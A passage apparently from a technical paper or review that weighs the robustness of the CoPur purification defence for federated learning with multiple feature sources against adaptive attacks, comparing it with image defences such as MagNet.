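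Errors in the learned manifold matter for single images, but they could be more serious for separate sources, because a false block can be arbitrarily far from the training data, while an attacked image usually stays close to a natural one. The honest blocks limit the attacker's choice of false block only if the server's model has learned how the sources are related.

The history of image defences also gives reason for caution about *CoPur*'s high accuracy under its targeted attack, because that attack did not take purification into account and MagNet looked excellent in tests of that kind. An adaptive test would have to trace the effect of a false block through roughly 110 steps of gradient descent, or approximate it well. It should also check that an attacker with more knowledge does at least as much damage as one with less.

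But *CoPur* has a theoretical guarantee that the image defences described here lack. Its recovery theorems bound the error under every attack on the permitted number of sources, including adaptive attacks, provided that their conditions hold and the search succeeds. The attacker may also know less, because one company in a consortium may have no access to the joined features of the others, whereas Carlini and Wagner could train copies of MagNet on public images.

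Mistakes on the manifold are still possible, but the attacker has fewer ways to reach them. An attacker who controls a whole image can move it along the manifold in any direction, whereas a false source has to agree with the honest blocks, so the attacker can change only that source's private factors.
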